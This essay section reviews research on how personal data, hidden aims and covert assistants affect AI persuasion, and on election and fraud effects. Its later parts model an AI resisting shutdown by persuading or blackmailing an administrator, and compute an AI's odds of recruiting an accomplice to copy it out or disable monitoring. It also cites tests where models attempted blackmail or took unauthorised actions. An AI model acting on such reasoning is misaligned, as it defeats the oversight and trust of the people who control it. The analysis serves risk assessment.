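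### What a system can know

The most obvious source of personal data is what people type. Somebody who asks for help with a resignation letter reveals that she is leaving her job, and probably why. An assistant with a memory can carry that fact into later conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a simple form of memory, in which software summarised each day's conversation and added the summary to the model's instructions for the next day. It also mentions drawing on settings where users describe themselves, such as ChatGPT's "custom instructions", and on data from other companies' apps. Some systems draw on a person's search history, according to *Personalised AI*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

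People mostly hand over this data for good reasons. According to CDT's policy brief *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025), developers argue that it makes assistants more helpful, reliable and appealing. An agent can't answer email without reading it. A system that wanted to persuade its user could therefore use data the user had already given it.

Software can also guess what people have not disclosed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, Reddit posts and the pictures people liked on Flickr. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) adds credit card spending and smartphone sensor data to these sources. Watches, earbuds and virtual reality headsets can supply bodily signals such as heart rate during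 a conversation.

Matz and colleagues describe how an advertiser could combine these steps. One program would predict each customer's personality from browsing and social media, and a language model would then write an advertisement for, say, an extraverted man of 33 who would pay up to $6 for toothpaste. Facebook had already announced that it would use AI-written messages in personalised advertising by the end of 2023.

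### When matching pays

Suppose a city wants support for a new tram line and has two messages, A about cleaner air and B about shorter journeys. Half the residents move 10 points when they read A and 6 when they read B. The other half do the reverse. If the city sends everyone the same message, opinion moves by 8 points on average, whichever message it chooses. If it always picks the right message for each resident, opinion moves by 10. If it picks correctly 70 per cent of the time, the average is:

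0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

Perfect knowledge of the residents adds 2 points here, and fairly good knowledge adds 0.8. A coin toss would pick the right message half the time and add nothing. Data would also add nothing if both messages moved every resident 8 points. Matching helps only if people differ in what persuades them and the persuader can tell them apart.

The benefit of matching also depends on what the matched message is compared with. Comparing residents who got the right message with residents who got the wrong one would show a gap of 4 points, twice the actual benefit of matching. If a good writer came up with a third message that moved everyone 9 points, the city would have to match more than 75 per cent of residents correctly to beat it.

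People seem to differ in how they respond to influence strategies. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) repeatedly exposed the same people to these strategies to estimate how well each one worked on each person. Strategies that worked on average had a negative estimated effect on many individuals. A second experiment found the same variation across three weekly sessions, and passing moods could not explain it. Personality measures, such as how much someone enjoys thinking, explained only a small part of the variation. This suggests that a persuader would learn more from a record of how a person has responded to each strategy (a "persuasion profile") than from a personality questionnaire.

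Political scientists have often found the opposite, that a message that persuades one group persuades others about equally well. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reviews this work. Both findings can be true if individuals differ in ways that have little to do with age, sex or party.

Even a long record of someone's writing helps only modestly in telling people apart. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The researchers asked language models to predict which replies had earned a delta, with or without the poster's past posts and comments, which averaged 784 per case. They trained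 one model to search this history and another to turn the results into a short profile. For a post about health policy, the first model might search for signs that the poster valued personal freedom above the collective good.

How much the profile helped depended on the measure and the model. Given one successful and one unsuccessful reply, a large Llama model would rank the successful one higher 65.4 per cent of the time without the user's history and 68.3 per cent with the profile. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed successes, rose much more, from 33 to 47 per cent. With GPT-4o mini, the profile made the ranking slightly worse. Earlier, general-purpose ways of summarising a user's history made that model's predictions worse on both measures. Park and colleagues found that what made a profile useful depended on the post and on the model reading it, so no single description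 of a person worked for every argument. They were also predicting whether replies written by other people would succeed, which is easier than writing a better reply.

### What the matched message competes with

Matz and colleagues reported some of the most favourable results for personalisation. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote messages for particular personalities, moral values or political outlooks. For example, to get an iPhone advertisement for extraverts, the researchers asked for one aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Messages written for extraverts and for people open to new experiences worked best.

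Most of these studies compared people whose personality fitted a message with people whose personality didn't, the comparison that made matching look twice as useful in the tram example. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they often can't tell whether the right message helped or the wrong one put people off. Only their last study compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. They took 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, found the trait on which each was most unusual, and had ChatGPT write advertisements for that trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more than people who saw a generic one. The difference for Nike shoes was $5, which could be due to chance.

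Participants gave these answers on a slider and did not have to buy the trip. Earlier in the series, people who saw only one message rated it as more persuasive when it matched them, but were not reliably willing to pay more. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also relied on ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They showed real Facebook advertisements to 440 people and then to another 804, who rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it suited their own degree of openness to experience. As with OpenAI's tests of o1, such ratings are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

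Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions and included both comparisons. In July 2023 they collected ten facts from each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument on one of four issues. Some people read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes. Others read one tailored to attributes they didn't have, or one written without any personal data. The table shows how far each kind moved opinion, compared with no message.

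| Issue | Matched (points) | Generic (points) | Wrongly matched (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message was more persuasive than the matched one, though the difference could be due to chance. It was clearly better on China and NATO. Without the generic message, the remaining two columns would have looked like weak evidence that matching helps. Matching on nine attributes worked no better than matching on one.

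One of their explanations is that the same argument for a policy may work best on almost everyone, like the third message in the tram example. Another is that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. Post-training may also push a model towards the most common opinion in a group, so that it writes for a stereotype. A letter about faith, hard work and grandchildren may put off a 60-year-old Baptist electrician even if he cares about all three.

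In a later letter, *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with two of their critics that the result doesn't rule out effective personalisation by AI. They thought other experiments might find it, and had described their estimate as a possible lower bound.

Results on real donations are similarly mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Matched posts suited the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity. Mismatched posts suited someone very different. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man got posts for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

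In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched posts brought no reliable gain over generic ones, and wrongly matched posts reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, matching increased donations and wrong matching made almost no difference. Readers gave 13.7 per cent of a ten-cent bonus to a matched post, 11.1 per cent to a generic one and 11.0 per cent to a wrongly matched one, so the gain from matching was about a quarter of a cent. Because all six posts competed for the same bonus, matching may have shifted money between charities more than it increased total giving.

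Human volunteers wrote the new posts in the second experiment, and they wrote the matched ones for people like themselves. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same as before. The new human posts might explain why matching worked better the second time, although the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI posts in how much matching helped. Readers rated the AI posts about the same whether they were matched (4.93 out of 7) or generic (4.94), so ratings alone would not have revealed the gain from matching. Wrong matching lowered the ratings of AI posts in both experiments, but not those of human posts. The model may have followed the profile more closely than people did, which would make a wrong profile more noticeable.

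A system that guesses people's traits will sometimes guess wrongly, and these two sets of experiments suggest that the errors can make its messages less persuasive. The experiments probably exaggerate this effect, because a real system would seldom get every trait wrong at once and could use a generic message when unsure.

### Personal data in a conversation

The idea that a little personal data makes AI much more persuasive comes mainly from Salvi and colleagues. They paired 900 people with either a human or GPT-4 for ten-minute debates on topics such as school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

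When GPT-4 had the data, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human who had no data. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. This resembles the finding Hinton described, but GPT-4 was given survey answers rather than Facebook pages. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

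The 81 per cent figure reflects both the use of GPT-4 and its access to personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 per cent compared with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. The data therefore accounts for the rise from 22 to 81 per cent, which makes the odds about 1.5 times as high. The evidence for this rise is weak (P = 0.04, just within the usual limit for significance), with 150 debates of each type. The researchers found hardly any difference in the style of GPT-4's arguments with and without the data. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it would in a longer reply.

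Larger experiments have not found a comparable benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments of 2025 tested personalisation in conversation on a much larger scale, and Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing it:

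- They put the listener's opening opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on successful conversations that included this information, along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They gave the same data to the reward model that picked each reply.

Using personal data added 0.43 points on average, with an uncertainty interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of using it added more than a point in any of the experiments. Telling a model to lead with information added five times the average gain from personal data.

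Part of the reason may be that a conversation supplies personal data anyway. A listener who says she opposes a railway because her own bus route has closed tells the system more than her age and party would, and a model with no profile of her can answer that objection. Experiments of this kind therefore compare a system that learns about the listener during the conversation with one that also had some information beforehand, so they don't show how much a system gains from knowing about the listener at all.

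Data about the decision may help a persuader much more than general data about the person. In the MindGames experiments, o3 was about twice as successful at persuading people who followed their own views when it could see what they knew and wanted, though this result comes from only a few games. By contrast, demographic and personality data did not consistently improve models' predictions in the PUPPET project.

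### Inferred traits on Reddit

The best-known test of personalisation outside the laboratory is also the hardest to defend. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how researchers, with approval from the University of Zurich's ethics committee, ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. They replied to 1,061 posts but kept only the 478 that had not since been deleted.

The system handled the posts in several steps.

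1. It assigned each post at random to a generic reply, a personalised reply or a reply in the forum's own style.
2. For personalised replies, one model read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
3. Language models drafted 16 replies.
4. Another model compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the software posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

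Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0 per cent of the time, generic ones 16.8 per cent, and those from a model trained to imitate successful comments 9.0 per cent. If the three groups were about equal in size, personalised replies earned roughly two more deltas than generic ones, which is far too few to show that the inferred traits helped. As in the British experiments, copying successful persuaders was not the best approach.

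All three did much better than ordinary users, whose direct replies earned a delta 2.7 per cent of the time. That comparison slightly favours the AI, because the human figure includes every careless one-line reply, while the AI posted only the best of its 16 drafts. But the personalised replies also did better than 98 per cent of the forum's most successful users, and the generic replies better than 96 per cent, so the AI needed no personal data to do well.

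The people in the experiment did not know about it and had not agreed to take part. They had asked to have their opinions challenged, but presumably by other people. The researchers had a model guess users' ethnicity and politics from posts written for other purposes, then used the guesses to influence them. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content, and the team planned to tell the forum afterwards, but neither step gave anyone the chance to refuse. *Can AI Change Your View?* mentions, as a sign of how well AI accounts could blend in, that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. This is a useful finding about detection, but the researchers got it by deceiving people. The profiling is especially hard to justify, because comparing generic AI replies with human ones would have produced nearly all of the results.

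### Memories and heartbeats

Demographic facts provide little information about an individual. Aristotle thought rhetoric could deal only with types of people, and a message written for a young, religious, left-wing woman is still aimed at a type. Two experiments from late 2026 used data that was more specific to each person.

In the DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, profiles drawn from a long survey about each person's life, habits and personality for a second, and neither for a third. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent as the days passed, and personal data made no difference to either.

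After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had only instructions to personalise and nothing to remember, so the instructions may have caused the reluctance, as the researchers acknowledge in a note. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

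The chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a position, so the trial can't show whether memory makes deliberate persuasion more effective. It does suggest how a system might learn more about people. Participants revealed more about themselves each day, and an exploratory analysis found that the number of personal details rose fastest when the chatbot had a memory. The difference was small, and participants didn't report being any more open with the chatbot that had a memory.

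Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot information that people did not know they were revealing. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the researchers gave the model these measurements and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. They did not tell participants about the sensing until halfway through.

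In the first half, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, opinions moved an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale. That would be nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. It is larger than the whole effect of many conversations in the British experiments, and more than twenty times the gain from personalisation there.

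An effect of that size from 24 people calls for caution, and the uncertainty interval runs from about 1 to 18 points on the longer scale. The chatbot without signals also had no instructions to infer or adapt to the person's state, so the study can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions. The chatbot with both asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which might have made it more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart rate. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate and seeing whether the advantage disappears.

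### Months with one person

An ordinary assistant may soon have a long private history of one person and months in which to learn from that person's reactions. None of these experiments gave a persuader that much. The DeepMind trial lasted five days, and the second of Kaptein and Eckles's experiments had three weekly sessions. Yet their results suggest that a record of someone's reactions is the kind of data most likely to help a persuader.

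A rough calculation shows how such a record could build up. Suppose an assistant has two ways of putting a suggestion to its user, and she accepts it 50 per cent of the time with one and 40 per cent with the other. The assistant would need to make about 770 suggestions to establish which works better by the usual statistical standards. It couldn't make that many in a ten-minute experiment, but at ten a day it would need eleven weeks. The suggestions could be about anything, such as which draft to send or when to take a break.

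A machine that couldn't safely experiment with requests to stay switched on could therefore still learn about its operator from hundreds of harmless suggestions. Those lessons might not carry over, because an operator who follows confident advice about wording an email might react differently to confident advice about a safety procedure. The operator might also change over eleven weeks, or notice the pattern.

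### Knowing a secret

All these experiments test whether personal data helps a system choose a better argument. It can also give a system power over someone, and the tram calculation doesn't apply to that.

Suppose an AI system can read the email of the administrator who is about to shut it down for the weekend. One message shows that he is worried about a demonstration on Monday. The system could tell him that the unfinished job will produce the figures he needs. If that is true, the email has helped the system find a relevant reason to keep running. Another message shows that he hid a costly mistake from his manager. The system could use this to frighten him into leaving it on, even though the mistake has no bearing on whether the job should continue.

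The system needs only a single fact to use the secret, and that fact would work on almost anyone in his position. It doesn't need a theory of his personality or a record of how he responds to different strategies. If the system openly threatens to tell his manager, it is using coercion, not persuasion. Some models have attempted blackmail in developers' tests. The system could also mention the mistake sympathetically and ask for nothing, leaving him to work out the danger.

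The average gain of 0.43 points comes from paid volunteers who told the researchers their age, politics and views on public policy. A stranger can do very little harm with information like that, so the figure doesn't show how much harm a system with access to private messages could do.

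## Does it work when the aim is hidden and the setting is ordinary?

A hidden aim might make a chatbot more persuasive than the experiments on open argument suggest, because listeners have a reason to be on guard when it argues openly for a new railway, but not when it seems to be giving neutral advice. People ask for that kind of advice every day. But in ordinary life nobody pays them to stay on the subject, which might make the chatbot much less persuasive. The fourth premise, that the effect survives outside experiments, depends on which of these differences matters more.

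### Bad advice from a helpful assistant

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people a series of imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional difficulties. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or dealing with a conflict by blaming oneself. People rated the options, talked them over with an AI assistant and rated them again.

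One version of the assistant tried to serve the user. A second had the hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, including charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional decisions, 13 per cent of choices shifted to a harmful option with the honest assistant, and 42 per cent did with an assistant that had a hidden aim, whether or not it also had the tactics. In the financial decisions, about 60 per cent shifted with either assistant with a hidden aim. With the honest one, 28 per cent shifted according to the paper's results section and 36 per cent according to its abstract.

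The list of tactics did not change how often people switched to a harmful option, but it did make the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29 per cent of people who used the third assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent for the second and none for the honest one. Even so, most people called all three helpful.

The second assistant may still have used tactics, since it was free to use any it had picked up in training, which probably included most of those on the list. The comparison was with an assistant that tried to help without pushing any option, so it doesn't show what people would have chosen with no assistant. People also didn't have to pay for the products they chose.

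### Gemini against six cards

A much larger set of experiments made people think their own money was at stake. For their 2026 paper on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic in one of three ways, and rated their view again.

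- One group read six cards with one-sided information and did not talk to an AI system.
- A second group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as promoting the riskier of two funds. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- A third group talked to Gemini with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

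Participants could then sign a petition, ask to see a financial or health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of Gemini changed more minds and strengthened more existing views | More people signed the petition, but donations did not clearly differ |
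| Investment | Both versions did better, and the manipulative instructions gave a further gain in strengthening existing views | More people invested their bonus, but requests for an adviser did not clearly differ |
| Health | Manipulative instructions changed more minds, but the covert goal alone strengthened fewer views than the cards did | No clear difference |

These results don't mean that Gemini failed to influence people about health, because it was compared with one-sided cards, which are harder to beat than no message. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, worked unusually well. Gemini also performed worse on health, where people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The researchers suggest this may be due to its safety training on medical topics.

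Manipulative wording was a poor predictor of success. In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when its instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8 per cent when they did not, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were associated with more. None of the cues predicted how people acted.

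The results for individual cues are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to fear when a listener was already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the appeal and its failure. The comparison of the two sets of instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. Its result is consistent with Sabour and colleagues' finding and with the PUPPET project, in which most manipulation detectors could not predict how far people's beliefs moved.

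Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their existing views strengthened less. These comparisons don't subtract the effect of the cards in each country, so the differences may reflect how readily people there agree to a researcher's request rather than how well an AI system can manipulate them.

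### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

All of these people discussed a subject researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let participants talk about whatever they liked.

The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, running on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After about four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people took part in the experiment, earning $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations with it, on any subject.

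For eight weeks, the assistants of 1,422 participants had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. An assistant could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. If a user who opposed basic income asked about losing a job to automation, the assistant might mention it as one possible solution and briefly argue for it.

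Everyone else used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of basic income, as in an ordinary persuasion experiment.

| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point agreement scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
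| Change in support for or against $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words on basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, while an effect of 0.36 would move them to the 64th. The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and it did not show up in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment. The change of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

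### Why the covert remarks did so little

The covert assistants rarely mentioned basic income, although the researchers had chosen it because it relates to jobs, money and automation. It came up in about 3.4 per cent of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the people with a covert assistant had seen a single mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share who had seen a mention to 60 per cent. Abortion and immigration would have been worse choices, since they came up in only 0.04 and 0.3 per cent of conversations.

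Rarity accounts for only part of the gap. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, for each of them. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The remarks must therefore have been weak. Fifty-odd words in the middle of a conversation about something else are much shorter and less dense than the sustained arguments that work in the British experiments. More of them did not help either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third predicted to give the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but their views moved no further.

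Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people rated their views straight after it, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who had given the assistant an opening in the last day before the survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the last week. These groups were not random, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers dropped a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the covert effect was already so small, so they did not measure the open conversation's lasting effect either. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in Britain, about 0.14 would have remained after a month, still four times the covert effect.

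A separate test suggests that hiding the aim did not make the remarks weak. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, a hidden instruction made the assistant more positive about social media. Their views moved 0.168 standard deviations more than those of people who got a balanced account, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. In these assigned conversations, the slanted assistant moved people's views about half as far as open argument did.

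Users with a covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they didn't use it any less during the eight weeks. The researchers conclude that a company trying covert persuasion would have to choose between small effects and a greater risk of discovery. That seems right for a company that sells a chatbot to the public, although a determined one could go further than the researchers did, by training the model to persuade or slanting the sources it draws on. The participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

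The result is weaker evidence about an AI system that works alongside the person who could switch it off. Basic income seldom comes up in conversation with an assistant, but an operator and an agent discuss the agent's own work all day, including whether a job should continue. The agent would have many chances to persuade the operator, though the operator might be paid to look for signs of bias.

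### Votes, texts and attention

Commentators have been arguing about the same gap in elections that Velez and colleagues measured within one group of people. In 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for leading candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Futurism reported that the Harris chatbot got one participant in 21 to change their vote, and the Trump chatbot one in 35.

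Persuading one voter in 21 would be a very good result for a campaign, but the campaign would first have to get voters to talk to the chatbot. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments "it's going to be very hard to persuade people even to engage" with such chatbots.

Chen and colleagues used two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign to estimate the cost of persuading one voter. They put it at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*. But they also found that traditional methods currently scale better, so a campaign might win its first votes cheaply with a chatbot and then run out of people willing to talk to it.

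A simplified version of the sum shows why attention matters so much:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one contact ÷ (share who have the conversation × share of those who are persuaded)

Suppose each text message costs a campaign 3 cents, one recipient in a hundred replies and talks to the chatbot, and one in twenty of those changes their vote. The campaign then sends 2,000 texts, at a cost of $60, for each vote it wins. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the reply rate would halve that cost. If people got tired of the texts and half as many replied, the cost would double, even if the chatbot were just as persuasive.

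American campaigns tried this in 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but had chatbots text voters anyway, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). According to industry figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), 5 to 10 per cent of people reply to such texts, and 10 to 20 per cent of those continue the conversation. One batch of 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

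If 25,000 people had those conversations and one in 21 changed their vote, the campaign would gain about 1,200 votes, which could decide a very close race. This estimate is generous, because the people who choose to chat with a candidate's bot probably include many who already support that candidate.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but thinks persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He thinks getting people's attention is harder, and that such bottlenecks will limit the systems' influence for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad ones. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that support his view on politics. In the last week of September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01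 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

### Where are the effects?

Tadepalli goes further than Simon and argues that AI persuasion doesn't work in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, the polls would probably have underestimated the Republicans instead. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept going for an hour or more, which is roughly one in every 300 to 600 voters texted.

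The evidence from advertising is weaker than it looks. An advertisement made with AI is a one-way message, and nobody had to talk to it, so it doesn't test what the experiments found. There is also no comparison group. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and many other things can move an election by four points. The midterms do rule out an effect large enough to outweigh everything else, which some of the more extreme predictions implied.

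Foreign influence operations look equally weak. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and unsuccessful ones may be easier to catch. But an operation that reached millions of people would be hard to overlook, so the lack of known successes is some evidence that these operations are weak.

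Tadepalli explains the gap by calling the experiments "easy mode". Participants volunteer their attention, trust the chatbot by default and, he suspects, don't hold their views very strongly. The covert experiment on Reddit supports him, because the AI accounts did very well with an audience that had asked for an argument. Linch regards that experiment as a more realistic test than most because it was dishonest. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and anybody using AI to gain power illegitimately would presumably lie too.

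Fraud is the clearest exception to the lack of visible effects. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and that extremist groups have used it to expand their recruitment. The institute points out that these cases don't show how effective the influence was or why it worked. But a false applicant needs to persuade only one employer, and a romance scammer can make a living from a few victims, so an opinion poll wouldn't detect either.

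### A few well-placed people

This suggests a reply to Simon and Tadepalli. A machine that wanted to escape control might need to persuade only one engineer to copy a file or one manager to approve a request, and would not need to win an election. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a small advantage over human persuaders would be enough.

Suppose a system approaches 100 people, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of doing what it asks, and suppose that what one person does has no bearing on the others. The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance that at least one agrees is:

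1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If 2 per cent of people would agree to help, a persuader who approached 100 of them would probably find an accomplice. Spam is profitable for the same reason. But the 2 per cent is invented. The experiments measured changes of opinion, small donations and signatures, and none tested whether people would do something that could get them fired.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because 2 per cent can be an average of two different situations. Perhaps a particular approach is equally likely to work on 4 per cent of people or on nobody, because everyone has had the same training about such requests. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one accomplice falls from 87 to 49 per cent.

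People also talk to each other. If the system approaches its targets one at a time and the first report ends the attempt, the result depends heavily on how many of those who refuse also report it.

| Chance that someone who refuses raises the alarm | Chance that the system finds an accomplice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 17% |

Even if nine out of ten people who refuse say nothing, the system's chance of success falls to about one in six. It could avoid this by approaching all 100 people at once, before any warning can spread. It would then still have an 87 per cent chance of finding an accomplice, but about ten people would report it. An accomplice who had only agreed to leave the system running would then be no use, since somebody could switch it off an hour later. It would be much more serious if the accomplice had sent a copy of the system outside the company,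 because nobody could undo that.

There may not be 100 suitable people. Only a few people can copy a particular company's model or turn off its monitoring, whereas a spammer can write to anyone with a bank account. If there are ten, the chance of finding an accomplice is 18 per cent even if nobody reports anything, and if there are five it is under 10 per cent. People in such jobs are also likely to know one another, so a warning is more likely.

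Close connections can help the persuader too. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that tries to influence a decision-maker both directly and through their allies, constituents and social media. A request seems more reasonable when two trusted colleagues already support it. But the AI then has to persuade more people, any of whom might notice, so it loses much of the advantage of needing to persuade only one.

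People other than the target can also raise the alarm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff discovered this because they saw unusual data transfers. According to the institute's later review, a model in an incident that summer used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. A maintainer is a good example of a well-placed person, because one approval can affect everyone who uses the software.

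The system also risks being caught. If a tenth of those who refuse report the attempt, a single approach has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 9.8 per cent chance of exposure. A system that weighed these chances would make the attempt only if it valued success about five times as much as avoiding exposure. A system that people trust and expect to keep using could lose its access, its memory or its place in the company if it were exposed, while one already due to be shut down would have much less to lose.

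## Would a machine persuade people for ends of its own?

Suppose an administrator is about to shut down an AI system for the weekend, and the system asks him to leave it running. The firm that owns the system may have told it to ask, perhaps because the firm bills by the hour. The aim would then be the firm's, just as the hidden aims in the experiments were the researchers', and the request would not be evidence for the fifth premise, that a system would use persuasion for its own ends.

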